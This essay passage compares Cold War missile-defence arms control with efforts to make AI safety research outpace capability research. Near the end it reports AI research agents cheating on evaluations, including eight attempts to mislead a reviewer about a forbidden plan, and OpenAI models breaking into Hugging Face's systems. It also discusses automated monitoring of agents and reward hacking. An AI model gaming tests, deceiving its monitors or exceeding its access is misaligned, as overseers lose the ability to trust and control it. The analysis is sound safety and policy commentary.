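*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) gives ideas a smaller role in the origins of the treaty. Senators attacked the American system as expensive and unworkable, and in August 1969 its funding survived by a single vote. Anger over Vietnam made it hard for Nixon to start new weapons programmes while the Soviet arsenal was growing quickly, and by late 1970 he badly needed a diplomatic success. The Soviet government wanted to limit American defences because they were technologically advanced. Nixon therefore gave up a system that Congress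 might not have let him finish, and in return the Soviet Union agreed to freeze its number of missile launchers.

Nixon said publicly that the agreements reduced the causes of fear on both sides, as Schelling might have, but he privately shared many of his critics' doubts about them. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) also questions the long-held view that superpower arms control was based on strategic stability.

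Cost and technical failure explain well why both governments were willing to give up nationwide defences, but less well why they signed a treaty of unlimited duration, which would still apply if someone found a cheap defence that worked. A government that only wanted to save money could have stopped buying interceptors without a treaty. A treaty also restrained the other side, which mattered only to a government that saw the other side's defence as a threat.

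This was the theory's main claim, but a general who had never read Schelling could have made the same point because he wanted his missiles to reach their targets. Kosygin's government changed its position within a few years of Glassboro, while Soviet scientists were spreading the argument, but also while the Moscow system was proving disappointing and the Soviet Union was catching up in offensive missiles. The contacts probably helped Soviet leaders see a limit on defences as a fair exchange, but they probably would not have accepted one if their own defence had been working better than the American one.

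### Multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can aim each at a different target. Missile defence gave American planners a strong argument for MIRVs, because they are a cheap way to overwhelm interceptors. In the earlier example, cancelling the defence takes 54 missiles with three warheads each but 160 missiles with one. The Americans worried about the interceptors around Moscow and about a network near Tallinn, which some intelligence analysts took for a second missile defence but which turned out to be a defence against aircraft.

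MIRVs help retaliation get through missile defences, which should make the nuclear balance more stable, but they also make a first strike more attractive. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and one wants to aim two warheads at each of the other's silos. With one warhead per missile, the attacker needs 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has, but with three it needs only 667 and keeps 333 in reserve. Each side's missiles also become more valuable targets, since one hit destroys three warheads.

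The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970. That year the superpowers discussed a ban, but each proposed terms that suited itself. The United States, which had already tested MIRVs, wanted to ban further tests and demanded on-site inspection. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let its engineers catch up.

The treaty removed the original argument for MIRVs, but the MIRVs remained. The accompanying agreement froze the number of launchers, with just over 1,050 on land for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, but did not limit the warheads on each missile. This gave both countries a reason to add more warheads. Cameron reports that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, made better weapons a condition of his support. American officials also wanted a technological lead to reassure NATO allies that the United States would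 still defend them. In 1985 Schelling complained that negotiators had argued about the number of weapons while ignoring changes such as greater accuracy, which made a first strike easier.

Some opponents of the treaty see this as evidence against the theory behind it. An essay reprinted in *From the Archive* (2021) calls the idea that each side's weapons are a reaction to the other's "simple (and incorrect)". If American MIRVs had been only a reaction to Soviet defences, the United States could have given them up in 1972. It kept them, which shows that the theory left out much of what drives weapons programmes, including allies, generals and the wish for an advantage. But a nationwide defence would still have given both sides another reason to add warheads.

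### The case for defence

A defence that is nearly useless against a full attack could still be very useful against a small one. If a single missile with five warheads were launched by mistake, the 200 interceptors in the example could send 40 at each warhead. Even if they sent only four, the chance of stopping all five warheads would be:

(1 − 0.2⁴)⁵ ≈ 99%

A limited defence could save several cities, which is a strong argument for building one. McNamara made a similar case in September 1967, when he announced a system intended to stop China's future missiles, not Soviet ones. The physicist Laura Grego discusses his speech in a chapter of Squassoni's *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021).

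Real interceptors have done much worse than those in the example. By Grego's count, the American system of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California failed in nine of its first 19 intercept tests. At that rate, four interceptors would have about a 95% chance of stopping one warhead, so 44 could defend against 11 warheads. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that a single missile launched by accident might carry five to ten warheads. That is just within the system's capacity, but a rogue Russian submarine could launch about 100.

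The 95% figure also assumes interceptors fail independently, but decoys could make them all fail together. In space, no air slows a light balloon, so it can follow the same path as a heavy warhead. Grego notes that the tests have not included the kinds of decoys an enemy would probably use.

Supporters also argue that defences could make disarmament safer. In 1963 the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, proposed "Arms Control Through Defense", which *From the Archive* (2023) reprints. If each side had good defences, it could accept limits on offensive weapons and worry less about cheating. Suppose two countries agree to keep 100 warheads each, and one secretly keeps another 100. All 200 could reach the other country if it had no defence, but only about 40 would get past the 200 interceptors in the example.

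But if the country kept its promise, only about four of its 100 warheads would get through, so it could no longer rely on deterrence. The plan therefore suits countries ready to depend on defence instead. It would be especially dangerous during the transition if one side's defence were ready first.

George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, argues in *The Case for Strategic Defense* that defences would remove the option of striking first. An attacker that can't predict which of its warheads will get through can't count on destroying every enemy missile. This is convincing for a defence of missile silos, and Schelling would have agreed, but it is less convincing for a defence of cities, which mainly weakens the other side's ability to retaliate.

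The moral objection to the treaty is harder to answer with arithmetic. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022), an American research group that favours missile defence, complains that officials came to treat the vulnerability of their own cities as useful and tried to make it permanent. A government's first duty is to protect its people, and it seems perverse to promise an enemy not to try. But if the enemy can offset a defence with 54 missiles, giving it up does not leave people much more exposed. The objection is much stronger where a defence would work, as it might against a country with a few simple missiles. The government then needs a good reason to forgo it, such as evidence that the defence would lead larger powers to add more weapons than it could stop.

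The United States also never wanted complete stability. It had promised to defend its allies, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first, and that promise was less believable if retaliation was certain to destroy American cities. In July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Schelling advised Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of general war. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Russians might use six and the Americans then 12, until somebody decided to strike first with everything. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* argues that this kind of coercion conflicts with the stability Schelling recommended elsewhere. That conflict helps explain why American governments accepted the theory only in part.

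### After the American withdrawal

When the Cold War ended, the Heritage Foundation's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* argued that countries that were no longer enemies should stop basing their relations on threats of destruction. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty so that it could build defences against countries such as North Korea. The next day, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force. Its collapse ended the most promising attempt to reverse the spread of multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s.

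Russia then began work on six new delivery systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater drone and gliders that manoeuvre at very high speed. All six can avoid missile defences, which supports Russia's claim that it was responding to the American withdrawal. But Grego notes that Russia's existing missiles could already overwhelm any American defence. The new weapons make sense mainly as insurance against much better defences in the future, or as projects that Russian designers wanted anyway.

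China has more reason to worry because its arsenal is smaller. If an attack left it with 30 warheads, even a poor defence might stop many of them. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese analyst whom Grego quotes, suspects that the United States is using North Korea as an excuse to develop technology it will later use against China. China has since expanded its arsenal considerably. Missile defence is probably one reason, along with American precision weapons and the American refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first. As for North Korea, Grego's chapter in Squassoni finds little evidence that missile defence has discouraged it.

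### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The programme, called Golden Dome, now has a more modest first stage. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that this stage will connect and improve existing systems by 2028. It is meant to deter a limited attack by a country such as North Korea, or a "decapitation" strike intended to kill American leaders before they can respond. A second stage, planned for 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

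Schelling's theory offers some support for the first stage. An enemy has less reason to launch a surprise attack if the leaders who would order retaliation are likely to survive. But other countries can't easily tell a small defence that will stay small from the beginning of a large one, and Trump's order describes a large one.

The most ambitious part of Golden Dome is a network of armed satellites that would destroy missiles in the few minutes after launch, before they release warheads and decoys. Satellites in low orbits move quickly over the ground, so at any given moment most of them are too far from the launch site to intercept a missile. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes companies competing to build this constellation, which does not yet exist. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026)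 cites an American Physical Society estimate that stopping a single modern solid-fuelled missile could require at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit. If an enemy can add one missile to a mass launch for less than it costs the United States to add 1,600 interceptors, the defence will fall behind much faster than in the earlier example.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, estimates it will cost $185 billion through 2035, and Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a system that fully met Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says the office estimated that the space interceptors alone could cost more than $700 billion. Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with the interceptors if they can't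 be made affordable. The Space Force hired 12 companies in April to develop prototypes and has since dropped several, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned the programme's cost and whether the country needs it.

Congress may cancel the space interceptors before anyone launches them in large numbers. Russia and China can't wait to see whether it does, because new missiles and submarines take many years to build. If they start building now and the United States later abandons the interceptors, Americans could face more warheads with no added defence against them.

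## AI safety research and AI capability research

Muehlhauser and Salamon proposed differential intellectual progress in 2012 because they wanted AI safety to advance faster than AI capability. A handful of companies now do much of the research on both, and their own AI systems do a growing part of it.

AI capability research enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety research tries to make the systems do what people intend and to limit the damage when they don't. It includes alignment (training a system to have the intended aims), interpretability (working out how a system reaches its answers), tests for dangerous behaviour, and monitoring meant to stop a system from doing harm even if it tries to. Some work is both, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. This makes the model safer, but also more useful to customers, including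 malicious ones.

### How much of the research is safety research

The newest figures are in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a sample week in July, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research. For research done by AI itself, the share was about 12%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic considers the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes them as the share for "safety monitoring", which would be narrower, but Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* also reports them as safety work in general.

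The two figures imply that safety received less than 6% of the computing power used for research led by people. For example, if a quarter of the computing power went to AI-run research, safety's share of the rest would be 4%.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety, using a fairly broad definition. McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical problems. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

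These numbers can't be combined into a trend, and one week at one company is a small sample. Like warhead budgets, they are also a poor measure of neglect, because some safety research takes few resources. But safety is far behind capability in all of them. Anthropic is known for its interest in safety, so its 6% may well be higher than the share at some competitors.

### Human feedback

The best-known case of spillover in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. This teaches it a great deal, but it may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To correct this, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices, usually with this formula:

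P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers that get high scores.

Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The technique also taught models to refuse harmful requests, and it helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract a huge number of users, which encouraged other companies to start competing.

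Paul Christiano, one of the inventors, later defended the work by arguing that companies would soon have found something similar, and that researchers had to deal with this fairly simple problem before they could study harder ones. The first argument is plausible, but it applies to the benefits as well. If other people were about to invent the method, Christiano and his colleagues brought forward both the safer models and the commercial race by about the same amount. The second argument is better, because the work let safety researchers start on the harder problems sooner than they otherwise could have.

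### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They gave dozens of language models a range of capability tests, combined each model's results into a single score, and calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

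Scores on some safety tests closely followed models' general capability. For well-known tests of moral knowledge and truthfulness, the correlation was around 0.8, so capability accounted for roughly 64% of the variation between models. A company could improve its results on these tests just by training a bigger model. Scores on tests of social bias and resistance to deliberate manipulation were much less closely linked to capability. More capable models got worse safety scores on a test of dangerous knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, because they knew more.

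A high correlation makes a rising score weak evidence of differential progress, but it doesn't prove spillover. Bigger models may give truer answers because they know more, even if research on truthfulness hasn't made any model more capable. The models in that study are now old, and the more useful test is whether researchers can improve a model's safety while its capability stays the same.

### Automated safety researchers

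In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran something close to that test with AI agents as the researchers (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). They chose ten kinds of failure: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violation, concealing uncertainty, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), obeying disguised harmful requests, and obeying harmful requests hidden in other material.

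Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark was the part of the gap to perfection that the method had closed:

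(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had therefore closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on three to five benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 57%, but a geometric mean of only 40%. Chen and his colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

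For all ten failures, the agents found methods that improved safety without failing these checks. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. So at least some safety training can improve behaviour without much effect on capability. However, the checks covered only three abilities and would not have rejected a method that made a model more capable.

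Chen and his colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal, for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human researchers 20%. This comparison favors the agents because it sets their best methods against average human ones. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method on deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests that the proposal closed about two-thirds of the gap.

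The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied at random with a standard deviation of three points, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

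An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150. But five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips for training, while one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. The agents still had a large advantage, mostly because they could test more ideas for the money.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on these ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with all its alignment training, closed 72%. This gives some hope that each generation of AI can help align the next, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the full training covers much more than ten failures.

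The main limit is that the agents could make progress because somebody had already identified each failure and built a way to measure it. An earlier version of the paper was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Chen and his colleagues warn that the agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also did not test whether the improvements would last through heavy training on other tasks.

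### Whether protection speeds up as much as capability

Capability research is becoming automated too. Anthropic's September measurements used a scale from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reported that Claude worked at this level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic based the measurements on its internal messages and documents, so outsiders can't easily check them.

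METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's data for about 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the estimate concerns "well specified tasks".

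Automation therefore seems to help most with clearly defined problems, in both safety and capability research. Safety research probably contains more poorly defined problems than capability research does. A programmer can find out in minutes whether new code runs faster. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long trials to observe it reliably. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

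*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility. Important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company would then believe its next system was safe when it wasn't, even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. If this happened, faster safety research would make matters worse, because the company would go ahead sooner.

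Automated researchers could also help safety more than capability. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising ideas than people to work on them. Capability research may depend more on scarce chips, which extra researchers would not supply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests starting with experimental work, where results are easier to check, and using it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. That seems the best available order, but it takes time that a company in a race may not allow.

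Anthropic has already met the problem of uneven speed in its own programming, where Claude writes code faster than people can review it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes. Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If automation makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

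Suppose again that a dangerous capability is ten years away and adequate protection sixteen. AI then makes 80% of capability research ten times as fast, which speeds up the whole by a factor of about 3.6. How long the protection gap lasts depends on how much of the safety research AI can speed up in the same way:

| Share of safety research that AI speeds up | Capability arrives | Protection arrives | Gap |
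|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | year 2.8 | year 4.5 | 1.7 years |
| 50% | year 2.8 | year 8.8 | 6.0 years |
| 30% | year 2.8 | year 11.7 | 8.9 years |

At 50%, the gap is as long as it would have been without AI, but it starts about seven years earlier. Nobody knows the real shares. Protection may also require laws and agreements, which AI may not speed up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by imagining the past century compressed into ten years, with people still thinking at their usual speed. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

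CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, describes a split between experts who expected automated research to cause rapid acceleration and those who saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. METR's later estimate somewhat supports the first group. A doubling is more than most software tools achieve, but it is far from an explosion, and it comes from one company.

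### Speeding up selected abilities

Some people would rather choose which AI abilities to advance than slow AI as a whole. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that the most worrying ability is doing AI research, because it could make everything else advance extremely fast. It proposes giving an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating that research, designing chips or producing catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train other advanced systems under supervision.

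Governments would also encourage AI abilities that help people cope with rapid change, such as forecasting, policy analysis, moral deliberation and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could offer grants or prizes, or promise to buy a system that met a certain standard. Forethought thinks a country could benefit if a rival had some of these systems too, much as the United States benefited if the Soviet Union locked its warheads. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race if they had access to useful AI.

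The plan's weakness is that the permitted and prohibited abilities may not be separable. A system good enough to analyse policy or predict technology would probably know a lot about AI research. Forethought admits that somebody could also give a permitted model a prohibited ability with a little extra training. It compares the rule to the law against financial fraud, which governments enforce without defining every possible fraud. But fraud usually leaves a victim who complains, whereas a company that secretly uses AI to speed up its research may have no obvious victim for years. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on whistleblowers and inspectors.

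In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, which means investing heavily in technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software, better vaccines and cleaner indoor air. This approach leaves AI development mostly alone. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about it because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. They also expect companies to release powerful models openly, which would make the models available to attackers.

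Their objection is strong against vaccines, which someone has to design for each new disease, but weaker against air filters, which work on germs nobody has seen before. Even if AI designed a perfect filter tomorrow, though, fitting it in most buildings would take many years. Neither measure would help much against Barnett and Scher's greatest worry, that people will lose control of AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the organisation where Muehlhauser and Salamon defined differential intellectual progress, and they no longer think speeding up protection is enough.

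Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later to use it for a worldwide halt. The halt might last decades, until researchers could show that it was safe to continue. Barnett and Scher rate this plan as the safest of four broad futures, though they concede that it would be hard to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI and would carry some risk of locking in bad government. The off switch is easier to defend than the halt, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree that being able to stop would be useful.

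### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might be able to design its own successor before most institutions were ready. It called for a verifiable way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development worldwide. The Next Web notes that Anthropic was careful about the idea of one company pausing alone, which would mostly change who was in the lead.

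The argument over slowing, or "pacing", AI had reached Congress by late July. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes negotiations over a bill alongside a White House framework that would give officials up to 30 days to examine powerful models before wider release. Such a review could catch dangerous products, but it would not slow research much, because a company can use a new model in its own laboratory while it waits.

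Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst who supported pacing, expected automated research to produce at least one advance a day of the kind that now takes three to six months. That would be a speed-up of at least 90 times, whereas METR later found a doubling. If Hammond is even roughly right, human reviewers could not keep up, so any agreement would have to be in place beforehand.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety could catch up. He called for government regulation, and Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk staff. Days earlier a departing Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, had accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In a serious accident in July, OpenAI's models had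 broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI afterwards paused some training.

Ghaffary reports mixed responses. President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had urged a slower pace, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

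Trump's dismissal is hard to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face, although one break-in does not show that AI threatens humanity. OpenAI's decision to pause gives Altman and Huang some support. But Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. If a company that favours caution can understate its own speed, voluntary promises need outside checks.

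Other critics fear giving governments so much power. In the debate that MINT Research describes, one such critic, McCord, proposed a test that the pacing plan failed. Carson, who supported the plan, replied that the Food and Drug Administration's emergency powers and the Federal Reserve's power to rescue banks would fail it too. He thought that the signatories wanted only to control training runs above a certain size, and that without public oversight the result would be "private authoritarianism". This is a fair answer to anyone who accepts those other powers, but officials could still use control over AI to favour friends or punish critics. The rules would therefore need to be narrow and open to challenge in court.

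A slowdown also delays medicines and other benefits, and some people would die waiting for them. Whether the delay is worth that harm depends on what people do with it. If most safety research has to wait until more capable AI can do it, a pause would gain little. If it depends on slow experiments and human judgement, even a year could be valuable.

### Differences from nuclear weapons

Governments built nuclear weapons, while private companies are building advanced AI. A company that holds back loses customers and investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out. But companies are easier to control than great powers. Baruch had no realistic way to punish the Soviet Union, whereas a government can fine a company, close its data centre or send its managers to prison. Forethought relies on such penalties, and on the fact that only a handful of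 companies can afford the largest training runs. This would help within one country, but countries would still have trouble trusting each other.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the evidence was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Methods exist for checking a warhead without revealing its design, but METR had nothing like them, so readers have to trust its conclusions without seeing most of the reasons for them.

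Unlike a stolen warhead, a stolen AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Keeping dangerous models from spreading therefore depends on preventing the first leak, and developers who release a model openly give up that control. Protective methods are just as easy to copy. Anthropic published the software that ran its automated safety researchers so that other developers could use it on their own models. However, the software improves whatever its benchmarks measure, so someone could use it to advance capabilities by replacing the safety benchmarks with capability tests.

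Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium or plutonium. Barnett and Scher base much of their plan on them, because training the most capable systems takes many thousands. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But chips have many ordinary uses, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years, even if the chips didn't improve. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium-235 for a uranium bomb, so controls on the material have lasted much better than a fixed limit on computing power could.

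AI systems can also act on their own. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Automated monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000. A second system marked roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them, according to Mint. Software therefore does most of the supervision.

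Unlike a warhead, an AI system can try to pass a safety test dishonestly. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their automated safety researchers proposed. Usually an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight cases it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The agents and the monitor that checked them for cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8.
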